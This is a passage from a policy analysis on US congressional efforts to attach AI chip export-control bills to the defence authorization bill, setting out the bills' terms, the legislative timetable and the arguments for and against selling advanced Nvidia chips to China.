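### Where the defence bill stands

House and Senate leaders wanted approval from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, before putting export control measures in another committee's bill. He gave it shortly before the hearing with Huang on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, names the bills as the OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts and says that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders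 needed.

These are the terms that Faisal reports:

| Bill | Reported terms | Main change during negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block other advanced-chip licences; limits on remote access | A shorter ban |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad | None reported |
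| MATCH Act | Limits on equipment sales and servicing, with 150 days for allies to act | Permission required for servicing, in place of a ban |

A power for Congress to block licences would go further than S. 4456, which requires only notice. That power would be much weaker if both chambers had to pass a resolution that the president could veto. The negotiators had not released their text by 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it within days.

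After the release, both chambers have to pass the text. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign it because he wants the military spending. He probably will, but he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, two days before its term ended.

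The schedule is just as tight this time. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If Congress sends him the defence bill after 22 December, he could leave it unsigned until this Congress ends on 3 January, and the bill would fail with no chance for Congress to override him.

On the day of Scott's announcement, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He also expected further concessions.

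### Whether the Husted–Warner measures are in it

Husted and Warner introduced their bills on 7 August. By then the Senate committee had approved its defence bill, the manager's amendment had taken shape and the House had passed its version, so the Husted and Warner texts could not have been in any of these. The House companions were older, however, and their sponsors filed four amendments in June.

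Three of the four proposals were apparently left out. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments that came to the House floor, most of which members adopted by voice vote in large blocks arranged alphabetically by sponsor. The block from Houchin to Neguse contains nothing from Mackenzie on the ten-year limit, from Miller on American subsidiaries or from Moylan on the China AI report. Its two amendments from Mast deal with military leave and workloads, not chip licences. The fourth proposal, Jefferson Shreve's on BIS hiring, may have been included, although no account of the December negotiations mentions it.

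The House adopted a narrower measure similar to the China AI Power Report Act. The amendment, from Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, directs the Pentagon's chief AI office to prioritize tracking China's AI capabilities and to have a strategy for countering hostile AI. It does not require the public production figures in S. 5382, and the Pentagon would have less reason than the Commerce Department to judge whether export controls are working.

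Negotiators can add provisions that neither chamber has passed, so the four bills could still appear in the final text. The ten-year limit and the subsidiary review are relatively easy to accept because the committee votes on them were unanimous. But the leaders have had to bargain over the chip provisions with several committees and an administration that has often sided with Nvidia. Members also seldom hold up a defence bill over the loss of a small, uncontroversial measure.

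A bill that is not included in the NDAA has only a few weeks left to pass. The Senate can pass it quickly only if no senator objects. If the four bills lapse on 3 January 2027, the House committee's approvals of their House companions will not carry over to the next Congress.

Both sponsors' seats were on the ballot on 3 November 2026, Warner's for a full six-year term and Husted's for the last two years of Vance's term. Any senator can reintroduce the text of a lapsed bill, even if its original sponsors have left the Senate.

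### The case for restricting sales

Supporters argue that computing power is the resource China most lacks. McGuire argued that a large sale of H200s would give Chinese laboratories computing power that Chinese industry could not supply for years, because Huawei produces so little compared with Nvidia.

They also doubt that the United States can keep chips sold for civilian use away from the Chinese military. An AI chip in an internet company's data centre can train a shopping assistant or a cyberattack tool, and an American inspector would struggle to tell which. Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services when asked. S. 4456 would make officials explain how each licence deals with the risk of military use.

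Warren adds an economic argument, predicting in the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that China will use American chips, copy them and put American companies out of business. The Republican sponsors put more weight on military power. Banks describes an arms race that will decide "the future of global military superiority".

Think tanks and advocacy groups on the right have taken a similar view. FDD Action (2026) endorsed S. 4456. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

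The public seems to lean the same way. A Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December found that 57 percent favoured strictly limiting sales of the most advanced chips to China and 36 percent opposed it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks, citing the survey, put opposition to such sales at over 60 percent. The closest figure to that comes from a different question, on which 64 percent said that chip trade policy should give priority to denying China a military advantage.

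### The case for selling

Nvidia has long argued that controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips have to write software for Huawei's, which makes Huawei's chips more useful and easier to sell abroad. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. Lost sales also leave American companies with less money for research. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal, although it has told investors to expect nothing.

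This argument is stronger for the long run than for the next two years. Software habits take time to change, and a Chinese chip industry with guaranteed customers will probably improve faster. But memory and manufacturing limit Huawei's output more than demand does, so Chinese firms cannot quickly make enough chips to replace Nvidia's.

Others in the industry object to the method. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, calls for a defence bill without provisions that would harm the American chip industry. Limits fixed in law can become outdated. S. 4456 would bar BIS from changing the technical thresholds until two years after the strategy, and a chip that looks dangerous in 2026 may be ordinary by then. Supporters can reply that BIS's freedom to adjust the limits also allowed it to relax them for the H200.

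The White House has tried to take a middle position, allowing sales of older chips to China while withholding the best ones. Lutnick argued in 2025 that the United States should sell enough to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The January rule also brings in tariff revenue. The administration had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July, though its AI adviser David Sacks had opposed the House version of the OVERWATCH Act.

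The truce over rare earths showed that export controls are useful in bargaining. Congress would take away part of that leverage by forbidding Blackwell sales, which gives a president another reason to resist a fixed ban. Supporters of the OVERWATCH Act see the loss of leverage as a benefit, because they think chips should never be offered as a concession.

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Beijing had condemned the plan to attach the bills to the NDAA as a threat to global supply chains. Beijing's case is strongest against the MATCH Act, which would restrict trade between China and companies in third countries whose governments might prefer to allow it. Factories that lose access to servicing also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances sold around the world, so shortages would spread beyond China. China could respond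 by restricting rare earth exports again.

China's policy weakens the American arguments both for and against selling chips. Beijing has been slow to let H200s into the mainland, apparently to protect demand for domestic chips. If it will not let its companies rely on Nvidia, sales cannot do much to keep them dependent. The delay also weakens the case for a ban, because a government desperate for computing power would presumably have let the chips in. S. 4456 would require officials to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to build its own chips if it could buy American ones, but only after the law had set the new limits.
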